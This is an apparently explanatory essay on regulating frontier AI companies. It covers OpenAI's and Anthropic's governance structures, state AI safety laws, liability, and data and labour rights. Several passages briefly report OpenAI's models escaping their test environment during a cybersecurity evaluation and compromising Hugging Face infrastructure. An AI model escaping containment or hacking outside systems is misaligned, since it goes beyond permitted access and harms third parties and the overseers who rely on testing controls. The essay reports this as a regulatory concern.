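# How to regulate AI companies: corporate structure, liability, data rights or workers' rights

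## What do critics of AI companies want to change, and why do they disagree?

The regulation of AI companies covers every legal or organised means of changing what they do, including statutes, lawsuits, corporate charters, union contracts and boycotts. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

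Critics of AI companies mostly agree that the companies are under too little restraint, but they disagree about how to restrain them. Some want to change who controls the companies, and others want to make them pay for the harm they cause. Others want to give people rights over the data used to train AI systems, or to strengthen the position of workers who build these systems or have to work alongside them. We call each of these approaches a lever. Other critics think all of these levers fail to address the real problem, which is how much economic power the companies hold.

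### What a frontier developer needs, and who decides

A frontier developer uses computing power, data, labour and enormous sums of capital to build a model. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

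Much of that money buys computing power. The journalist Karen Hao criticises the industry's methods in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), she said that researchers once trained models on a powerful laptop, and that the richest university laboratories used perhaps a dozen chips. Companies now use hundreds of thousands of chips to train a single model. The chips sit in data centres, which need land, electricity and water.

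AI companies train their models largely on text, images and code that other people made, and they didn't ask most of those people for permission. Hao told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that OpenAI's researchers receive million-dollar pay packages, while Kenyan data workers (people who label, write, rate or filter training material) earned about $2 an hour. One of them, Mophat Okinyi, worked for the outsourcing firm Sama on a team that sorted sexual content, at one point with a quota of 15,000 pieces a month. OpenAI needed this work to build a filter that would make its models suitable for consumers.

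Executives decide what to train and when to release it. They answer to a board, which answers to whoever can appoint or remove its members. At most companies, that means shareholders. OpenAI's board answers to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and at Anthropic a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, helps choose directors. People disagree about how much difference these arrangements make. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

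Harm can occur at any point on this chain, including before there is a product. Okinyi's work damaged his mental health, and his wife left him. According to Hao, Google planned a data centre in Chile that would draw on a public water source during a historic drought, taking more than a thousand times what the local residents used. Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After release, AI products injure some users, and some employers lay off workers because they believe, rightly or not, that a model can do the work.

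Each lever takes hold at a different place:

| Point on the chain | What happens there | Harm that can follow | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The developer gathers data and hires people to prepare it | Use of creative work without consent or pay; badly paid, distressing work | Data rights; organising by data workers |
| Decisions | Executives and directors choose what to train and release | Release or testing without adequate safeguards | Corporate structure; pressure from engineers |
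| Use | Employers, schools and hospitals adopt the system | Lost jobs, surveillance, worse service | Collective bargaining and workplace rules |
| Consequences | Someone suffers injury or loss | Costs that fall on people outside the company | Liability |

The table has no separate row for capital and computing power. Critics who want to act on them usually propose a structural remedy, meaning a measure that changes who owns or controls parts of a market, such as a break-up.

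### Control of the company, or a say for everyone else

OpenAI began as a nonprofit because its founders believed that AI development should not be tied to profit. They then chose a kind of AI that cost more than a nonprofit could raise, so they set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit to bring in money. Hao told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that some staff joined because they believed the nonprofit could still stop commercialisation if it had to.

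The case for putting control first rests on that belief. When OpenAI sought to restructure in 2024 and 2025, campaigners, including former employees, pressed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in control. They argued, roughly, that every other safeguard depends on executives who are willing to carry it out. A board with a public mission and the power to dismiss those executives could act before a model is released, without waiting for a legislature or a court.

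Hao drew a different lesson from the same company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Hao was struck that three board members could redirect what she called the most consequential technology of the age, that a slightly wider circle of investors then stepped in, and that nearly everyone else on earth had "zero say, zero participation." On this view, a better board would not solve the problem, because a few people would still be making the decisions in private. She argued that a technology can benefit everyone only if a broad base of people takes part in making it.

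*Empire of AI* turned that observation into a theory. Hao calls the companies empires, and in a later interview with Giussani for the *Green European Journal* she gave four reasons. They lay claim to resources that are not theirs, such as personal data and the work of writers. They exploit labour, both when the technology is produced and when its use erodes workers' rights. They control knowledge by funding most AI researchers and by making their products the way people learn about everything else. And they justify all this as a civilising mission, claiming that their own success will lead to utopia and that a rival's victory, usually China's, will lead to ruin.

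Hao's programme follows from the first two reasons. The companies need data, land, energy, water and labour to build their products, and schools, hospitals and government offices in which to deploy them. She calls these "sites of democratic contestation." She told Hendrix that the public has come to feel that Silicon Valley owns these things, but that other people own them and can refuse to hand them over. Her examples of refusals already under way are lawsuits by artists and writers over training data, artists altering their images to degrade models trained on them, the Hollywood writers' strike, and the Chilean campaign against Google's data centre.

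Hao also says she does not oppose AI as such. Her model of good practice is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand that wanted to transcribe its archive for people learning the language. The station first asked its community whether it wanted a speech-recognition tool. It then asked people to donate recordings, explaining how it would use and protect the data, and within days collected a couple of hundred hours of audio, enough to train a working model. Hao wants many more small, task-specific systems like this. Following the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, she also wants tools that assist workers, such as an aid for doctors reading scans, instead of the tools companies are aiming for, which would replace workers.

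Hao said in May 2025 that she used to answer every question about solutions with "regulation at the federal level," but had given up on it. Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. She argued that pressure would have to come from the grassroots, partly so that better leaders would later have something to build on. She later told Giussani that strengthening labour rights and protecting civil society also count as AI governance. She compared AI with the fashion industry, where consumer campaigns, worker organising and government rules together improved conditions in the supply chain without eliminating the industry. She wants people who can do without the companies' products to boycott them, and governments to help create a market for alternatives.

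The programme is stronger as a diagnosis than as a plan, and Hao admits she does not have specific recommendations for every site. Refusal works best where a company needs something specific from a particular community, but even then it is slow. The Chilean activists had to draw enough attention to reach Google's headquarters in California, which sent representatives who spoke only English. Withholding training data is even harder, because one writer's withdrawal makes no noticeable difference to a model trained on a large part of the internet. The programme's success also depends largely on whether small models can do what people want from AI. Te Hiku's system transcribes speech very well, but it does not write software, and customers now pay frontier developers for systems that do.

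### Why different harms lead to different remedies

A critic's choice of lever depends mostly on which harm that critic fears most.

Critics who fear a catastrophic accident tend to want control over companies' decisions, or safety rules that apply before release. If one failure could injure thousands of people, damages paid afterwards come too late, and the company may be judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay in full and so is not fully deterred. Those of them who favour liability hope the threat of a very large bill will change companies' behaviour in advance.

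Critics concerned about extraction see a harm that occurs even when the model works perfectly. A better contract or the power to refuse the work would have helped Okinyi, but no safety test would have. These critics therefore favour data rights and labour rights.

Job loss is an unusual harm because it is close to the purpose of the product. OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A board faithful to that mission could approve a system that puts a great many people out of work. Critics concerned mainly with jobs therefore look to collective bargaining and rules on how employers may use AI, or to compensation such as a universal basic income.

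They disagree with critics of concentrated power about compensation. Altman has long supported a basic income, but Hao told Democracy Now! that the premise is anti-democratic because companies would make payments that elected governments should make. People who share that worry think a company can have too much power even if it is safe, generous to artists and considerate to its staff. For this reason, the AI Now Institute, a research group, centres its programme on economic power.

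These groups also distrust one another's priorities. Hao objected in 2023 that President Biden's executive order on AI had fears of human extinction "stapled" onto sensible rules about testing and discrimination, and she blamed policymakers' reliance on advice from the companies. In June 2025 she accused Altman of using the prospect of rogue AI to steer senators away from questions about jobs, the environment and copyright. Thirteen months later OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. Hao may well have been right about the tactic, since a company can gain from talking about a distant danger while ignoring a present one. But the danger was less distant than her account suggested, and a programme focused on data, land and labour does little to address it.

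### The rules already in force

American law has so far responded mainly to the fear of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first such law, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies*, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest laboratories reach. Large developers must publish a framework for managing severe risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Center Forward (2026) also lists published risk assessments and whistleblower protection among the law's provisions. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation. Because that sum is trivial for a company worth $1.4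 trillion, the law relies largely on publicity.

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. The law at first differed markedly from California's in its definitions, duties and penalties, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker said at the time that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. SB 315 goes further than California's law by requiring an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices every year. Edinger (2026) highlights this requirement in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*.

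The case for laws like SB 53 is that lawmakers don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, warns that regulating too early may entrench the wrong policy, while waiting too long may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets the companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, and gives public bodies a way to check their claims. The resulting evidence can then inform stricter law. *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, reaches a similar view from the free-market right. It recommends starting with compulsory disclosure because AI moves too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

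SB 53 arguably requires little that is new. Brookings observes that much of it codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow, though it does prevent a company from gaining an advantage over its competitors by dropping them.

The laws also leave a great deal out, some of it deliberately. Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators shifted from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over that bill. The laws also do not cover payment for training data, the wages of data workers, layoffs or the size of the companies. Even for the risks they do cover, the thresholds are high. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. The Hugging Face break-in seems to fall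 well short of that. OpenAI reported it to the European Union's AI Office, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* contrasts this with recent assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers, who defend SB 53, also want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

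The state laws may not survive. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported. KPMG (2026) warns that federal law could override state law (preemption), but also thinks that the three statutes could become a national standard in practice. This could happen because a developer with customers everywhere will probably find it easiest to follow the strictest common rule, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* explains.

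The US government's own answer is a voluntary one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, together with OpenAI's president. Under its terms, described in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), each company should have internal controls that track its models' dangerous capabilities and alignment and stop the models from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run those controls, and an external auditor should verify them. An independent committee of the board should oversee the team, read the auditors' reports and see that the company fixes the problems they find. Several of the signatories' existing practices match parts of the accord.

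Trump called the accord "morally binding," but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, but Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked. The companies also appoint their own auditors, and it is unclear who will judge them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and so has an interest in the answer, but a developer that may choose any auditor could still choose a lenient one.

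The accord also doesn't mention compensation. It doesn't establish robust legal liability, impose regulation or end the race between developers. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the harm to Americans would take all three.

### Four tests for any lever

We can compare these very different remedies by asking which harm each one addresses, whether it acts before or after that harm, who can enforce it, and how a company can avoid it.

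SB 53 covers catastrophic accidents and very little else. It requires companies to publish safety frameworks before any harm occurs and to report incidents afterward. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so an injured person depends on that office to act. Because each company writes its own framework, it can reduce its obligations by promising little. The White House Accord addresses much the same harm and also applies beforehand, but a signatory that breaks it faces only some embarrassment.

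The refusals that Hao recommends are easier to enforce, because a town or a union can withhold what it controls without anyone's permission. But a company may be able to get what it needs elsewhere or through a contractor. OpenAI obtained Okinyi's labour through a contractor in Nairobi, which distanced the company from any claim he might make as an employee. An OpenAI employee told Hao that the company was running out of land and power in the United States, and Altman went to the Middle East and made a deal for data centres there.

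## Can a company's legal structure make it put its mission before profit?

Company directors owe legal duties to particular people, and usually only those people can sue when directors neglect those duties. Anyone who wants an AI company to put its mission ahead of profit can therefore try to change whom the directors serve, who can sue them, or both. OpenAI and Anthropic have each changed what their directors must consider, but a public official has a clear power to enforce the change only at OpenAI.

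### What directors owe, and who can sue them

In an ordinary American company, directors serve the company and its shareholders, but they have considerable discretion in how they do so. Courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on proper information and with no personal stake in the outcome. A board can delay a product for safety reasons and argue that a disaster would have cost shareholders more. Directors are more open to legal challenge when they openly put something else ahead of shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a defence that Craigslist's controlling shareholders had set up against eBay, a minority shareholder, to protect Craigslist's culture of community service. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company could not deliberately decline to pursue its value for shareholders.

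The public benefit corporation (PBC) removes that obstacle. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into the company's charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A PBC board that gives up revenue for safety has a good legal defence, but a board that takes the revenue usually has one too, because the duty to balance permits either choice.

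The people a public benefit corporation is meant to benefit cannot sue to enforce its purpose. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal and AI experts, nonprofit organisations and former OpenAI employees, stressed this in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Only shareholders can ask a court to correct how the company balances its purpose against profit, and most of them would prefer it to favour returns.

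Unlike a for-profit company, a nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose and to the public as its beneficiary. The state attorney general enforces that duty. According to the coalition, Delaware law treats a transaction that clearly threatens a charity's purpose as not binding, even if the directors who approved it had no personal interest in it.

When a charity controls a company, the attorney general can influence the company's decisions through the charity. The extent of that influence depends on how much the charity controls, so most of the argument over OpenAI's restructuring was about control.

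### How OpenAI went from a charity to a PBC

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the founders did not want a company answerable to shareholders to build it first. In their founding announcement, they promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million.

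By 2019 OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power, and a nonprofit cannot sell shares. Its leaders surrounded the for-profit subsidiary they created that year with safeguards:

- The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's charter came before their returns.
- Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.
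- The nonprofit would govern any AGI that OpenAI built. Microsoft, a key investor, had no rights to it.
- The subsidiary capped investors' profits, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

The cap affected investors' incentives as well as how profits were divided. Suppose an investor puts in $1 million under a tenfold cap. Once the stake has returned $10 million, the investor gains nothing from further profit and so has no financial reason to press for a risky release that might return $100 million.

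Altman told Congress in May 2023 that this structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to dismantle most of it. The for-profit would become a PBC and run the business alone, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general would have lost nearly all their influence over the business, because they supervise charities and the charity would no longer have controlled the business.

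In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general and a public campaign against the plan, OpenAI reversed the plan's central part and decided to keep the nonprofit in control of the new PBC. OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that extensive negotiations followed. In October, he and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions, which are listed in a memorandum with California and a parallel statement from Delaware.

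The comparison below draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which the coalition published a few weeks later.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security decisions only |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the company | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Safety and security decisions; choice of directors |
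| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | The company, by default | The company, subject to the nonprofit's powers over safety and the board |
| What is the nonprofit's financial share? | About 2% of the equity, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares, or 9–19% | 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |

### What OpenAI promised California

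The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is an agreement with OpenAI that neither side can end alone, and a San Francisco court resolves disputes over it.

Its most important term is that, on "safety and security issues", the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the financial interests of shareholders or anyone else. For example, they must disregard the revenue a model would bring shareholders when deciding whether it is safe enough to release. On other subjects, such as setting prices or lobbying a legislature, they balance the mission against shareholders' returns and other interests, as the directors of any PBC do.

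The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and a contract gives the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security. It can demand measures to reduce a risk, and it can halt a model's release even when the model falls within the permitted risk thresholds, which OpenAI writes itself.

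The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but is not allowed to sit on the PBC's. The chair can attend every PBC board meeting and must be given the information its directors regularly receive. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the Foundation one year to have at least two directors, including the chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board. The Foundation's other directors may sit on both boards if they take annual training on how their duties to each differ.

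Several other terms are meant to enable the Foundation to oversee the PBC. The PBC must supply, free of charge, the staff, technology and research access that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles disputes about what is reasonable. The PBC must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, which Delaware does not normally require of PBCs. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a serious cut in the Foundation's own rights. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, but the memorandum grants no veto. To block a proposal, the attorney general would probably have to convince a court that the Foundation was breaching its charitable duties.

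Much depends on what counts as safety and security, and the public cannot find out. The memorandum's definition includes everything the committee does, but the committee's powers come partly from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to disclose the relevant contract language and whether the committee had any say over the company's contract with the Pentagon. A broad reading of the definition would cover that contract, while a narrow one might cover little beyond tests before a product launch.

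A director who considers only the mission could still decide to move quickly. OpenAI's charter states that the organisation must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society. The director could sincerely believe that a delay would let a less careful competitor get there first, and that OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead. Profit would then matter as a means of serving the mission. The memorandum forbids directors to favour shareholders, but it would be very hard to write a rule against this reasoning.

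### Class N stock and the Foundation's 26% stake

The Foundation controls the PBC's board through special shares called Class N common stock, which are separate from the ordinary shares that make up its 26% stake. Class N gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a power to remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to alter its stated mission, sell material assets or issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval to create stock that votes on the election of directors, with an exception for one class of ordinary shares.

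The Foundation could therefore sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the board. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) warned prospective investors of this in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring.

A sale would still weaken the Foundation a little. Under the PBC's certificate of incorporation, shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow share ownership, the other shareholders hold 74% of the votes and would need about nine-tenths of those to remove a director whom the Foundation supports. If the Foundation sold all its shares, they would need only two-thirds. The Foundation would choose the replacement either way, so shareholders could not install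 their own candidate. But they could remove a director who kept putting safety ahead of revenue, and the remaining directors would presumably take that into account in their own decisions.

Keeping the shares also has a drawback. The Foundation holds a warrant as well, which is a right to receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, so if the number of shares stayed constant, the company would have to be worth at least $5 trillion for the warrant to take effect. Not For Private Gain worried that this would give the body responsible for stopping a dangerous release a financial reason to hurry. If the Foundation sold its ordinary shares, it would gain less from a fast release, but it would also have less protection against the other shareholders.

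The Foundation can also give up Class N altogether. The memorandum leaves that choice to the Foundation's board, subject to its charitable duties and the requirement to notify the attorney general. OpenAI also plans to list its shares, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Class N powers will survive.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a PBC with no charity above it. Its equivalent of the Foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to the company's announcement of a later appointment.

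Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a design in which the number of directors chosen by the trust would rise in stages to a majority.

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's board had seven seats in early October 2026. The trust had the right to fill four of them, common shareholders two and investors with preferred stock one. But one of the trust's seats had been empty since May, which left three directors on each side. Because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties, the trust's directors could not outvote the others until the trustees filled the vacancy.

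The prospectus preserves the trust's right to elect a majority and adds a new power for Anthropic's seven co-founders. Through a company of their own they hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic can sell as many ordinary shares as it likes without diluting that percentage, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, pointed out. Ordinary investors normally cannot elect a single director against the founders' wishes. (Anthropic has a Class N too, but it consists of non-voting shares that mostly belong to business partners, and it has nothing to do with OpenAI's.)

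It has been harder to establish how shareholders could change the trust. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of them could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Critics pointed to this power, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

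In October 2026, loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation, which requires the trust's agreement to convert Class T stock into ordinary shares. The override was presumably in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. Mowshowitz read the prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which carries a vote on a few limited matters.

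Anthropic's trustees are more independent than the OpenAI Foundation's directors, since no trustee has money in the company. But their powers are narrower. The Foundation can halt a release, while the trustees choose directors and give advice but have no authority over daily management or strategy.

The directors whom Anthropic's trustees choose must also balance profit against the mission on every subject, including safety. Anthropic's structure allows its board to put the mission first, while OpenAI's requires its board to do so on safety. Because Anthropic's structure includes no charity, state attorneys general do not have the supervisory role that they have over the OpenAI Foundation.

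### The case for putting structure first

The campaign against OpenAI's 2024 plan based its case on the organisation's purpose. Not For Private Gain quoted Brockman as having said that the mission was for AGI to go well, not for OpenAI to be the one to build it. If so, building AGI is only one means to that mission and may at some point conflict with it. For example, OpenAI promised in its charter that if a careful, like-minded project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project, which no ordinary investor would want. The coalition therefore argued that people with a legal duty to the public must have the final say in such conflicts, and that a public official must be able to hold them to that duty. It added that a large payment could not make up for losing control of a leading AI company, because no amount of money could serve the charity's purpose better than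 that control.

The legal part of this argument is correct. Under the 2024 plan, the attorneys general could have supervised the charity's grants in health care and education, but not the company's decisions about its models. If the public benefit corporation had ignored its purpose, only shareholders could have sued.

The claim about money is weaker, because it assumes that the nonprofit would use its control. In October 2025 the Foundation and the PBC had the same directors, apart from Kolter, so the directors were largely appointing and removing themselves, with little supervision. Not For Private Gain conceded that if the shared directors became loyal mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's power over the board would be "effectively meaningless." That power would then mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. OpenAI had considered giving the nonprofit special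 voting rights in February 2025, when Musk was trying to take over the company.

The coalition called the final terms a substantial improvement on the original plan, chiefly because of the rule on safety decisions, the power to halt a release and the Foundation's right to appoint directors. It also welcomed the PBC's adoption of the charter, though the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it is not in the certificate of incorporation and so does not legally bind the company. It regretted that the mission does not come first in areas such as lobbying, and that the nonprofit will no longer govern AGI. Overall, it still thought the restructuring ran against OpenAI's charitable mission.

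Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That was too strong, as Kolter later testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. But Weissman was right to look at what the nonprofit had done, because the Foundation's powers have no effect unless its directors use them.

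### OpenAI's case for restructuring

OpenAI argues from its charter that serving its mission requires raising tens of billions of dollars, because only an organisation at the frontier can influence how AGI turns out, and staying there costs that much. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that nonprofit status had made it hard for OpenAI to raise capital and to pay employees in shares. Researchers who can get shares at a competitor have a reason to go there.

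This is a good argument for selling shares, which OpenAI had been able to do in a limited form since 2019, but a much worse one for ending the nonprofit's control. OpenAI gave up its plan to end that control in May 2025, and investors did not leave. By July 2026 the company had filed initial paperwork to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that Aguilar and Bracy thought could reach $1 trillion. Investors seem to have pushed hardest for removing the profit caps, since Not For Private Gain cited reports that they had made recent funding conditional on this change. That dispute was about who would receive the profits, and OpenAI could settle it without taking away the Foundation's powers.

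OpenAI also argued that the restructuring would make the charity rich. The Foundation has promised $25 billion for work on diseases and on protecting society from AI's risks, far more than the old nonprofit could have spent. It is less clear whether the charity got a fair price. OpenAI has not published the details of the old caps or the full terms of the warrant, and Aguilar and Bracy say that no independent appraiser confirmed the exchange was fair.

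In 2019 OpenAI said that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe to investors and staff. Even ten times as much would have left about nine-tenths of the value with the nonprofit, compared with 26% and a warrant now. If OpenAI instead becomes a very good business whose profits never reach the caps, the new stake is worth far more than the old 2%. The charity therefore gave up much of its claim in the extreme case, which its founders had created it for, and received a bigger share in the ordinary one.

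### The "amoral drift" argument

Some sceptics think the pursuit of profit will gradually weaken any structure of this kind. In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described one way this could happen, which they called "amoral drift". A company might avoid polluting a river, at some cost to its profits, with the approval of most of its shareholders. A buyer who intends to pollute then offers slightly more than the current share price. Each small shareholder knows that one sale will hardly affect the outcome, so they all sell, and the company ends up polluting although most of its original shareholders would have voted against it. A 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic.

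The takeover in that story would be very unlikely at either company today. Someone who bought every ordinary share in OpenAI still couldn't choose its board, because the Foundation appoints it. A buyer of Anthropic would have to overcome both the trust and the founders' 50.1%.

A frontier developer can also drift from its mission without a takeover, because it depends on investors who can put their money elsewhere and engineers with shares who can join a competitor. To keep both, managers will keep offering better terms, and each concession may look reasonable on its own. OpenAI's history fits this pattern well. It had no investors in 2015, investors with capped profits in 2019 and investors with uncapped profits in 2025.

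Microsoft's old contract with OpenAI excluded AGI from its rights to OpenAI's technology, and the new one does not. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release without considering the effect on shareholders, but the company will still have to pay for the computing power it has ordered.

The committee still has the legal power to say no. The drift argument is a prediction about whether directors will want to use that power, and about what OpenAI will ask for at the next renegotiation. The events of 2025 count against the claim that drift is inevitable. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to end the nonprofit's control and had announced that it would. It changed course while dealing with two public officials who could sue it and who did not depend on it for funding or a salary.

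If Mowshowitz has read Anthropic's prospectus correctly, the people who can overrule the trust are founders and employees, many of whom own shares. They may care about the mission more than most investors do, and relying on them may have been reasonable so far. But if they stopped caring, nobody outside the company would have the kind of authority over it that Bonta and Jennings had over OpenAI.

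Even attorneys general have something to lose if a company leaves their state. OpenAI's memorandum with California opens by listing the thousands of jobs the company provides in the state and the more than $1 billion a year it adds to the economy. The first numbered term commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters there. When Attorney General Bonta announced the concessions he had won, he included this commitment alongside the promise to prioritise safety.

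## Have these structures restrained OpenAI and Anthropic in practice?

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He was back within five days, and three of those four directors left the board. This remains the hardest test of either OpenAI's or Anthropic's structure, but a federal trial, Anthropic's stock-market listing and a year under the October 2025 settlement have since shown more about how these structures work from day to day.

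### The five days in November 2023

The board had a strong legal position under the 2019 structure, which put the mission ahead of investors' returns. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The directors said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and explained little else.

OpenAI's value lay mostly in its researchers and in computing power supplied by Microsoft, which also held a licence to OpenAI's technology. On 20 November Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, and it was ready to take their colleagues too. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Many of them had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to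 dismiss Altman, also signed.

The board could dismiss Altman but could not make employees stay and work for a successor. The *New York Times* reported that one director, Helen Toner, told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. OpenAI's charter arguably supports that view, since the mission is for AGI to go well, whoever builds it. But if the board had held firm, much of the work would probably have moved to Microsoft, which had no such mission.

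Some employees supported Altman's return for reasons other than money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified in 2026 that she had seen his return as the best way to keep the company from disintegrating. The directors had given employees like her little reason to side with them.

It is also unclear whether the dismissal was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed it for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not prompted its decision.

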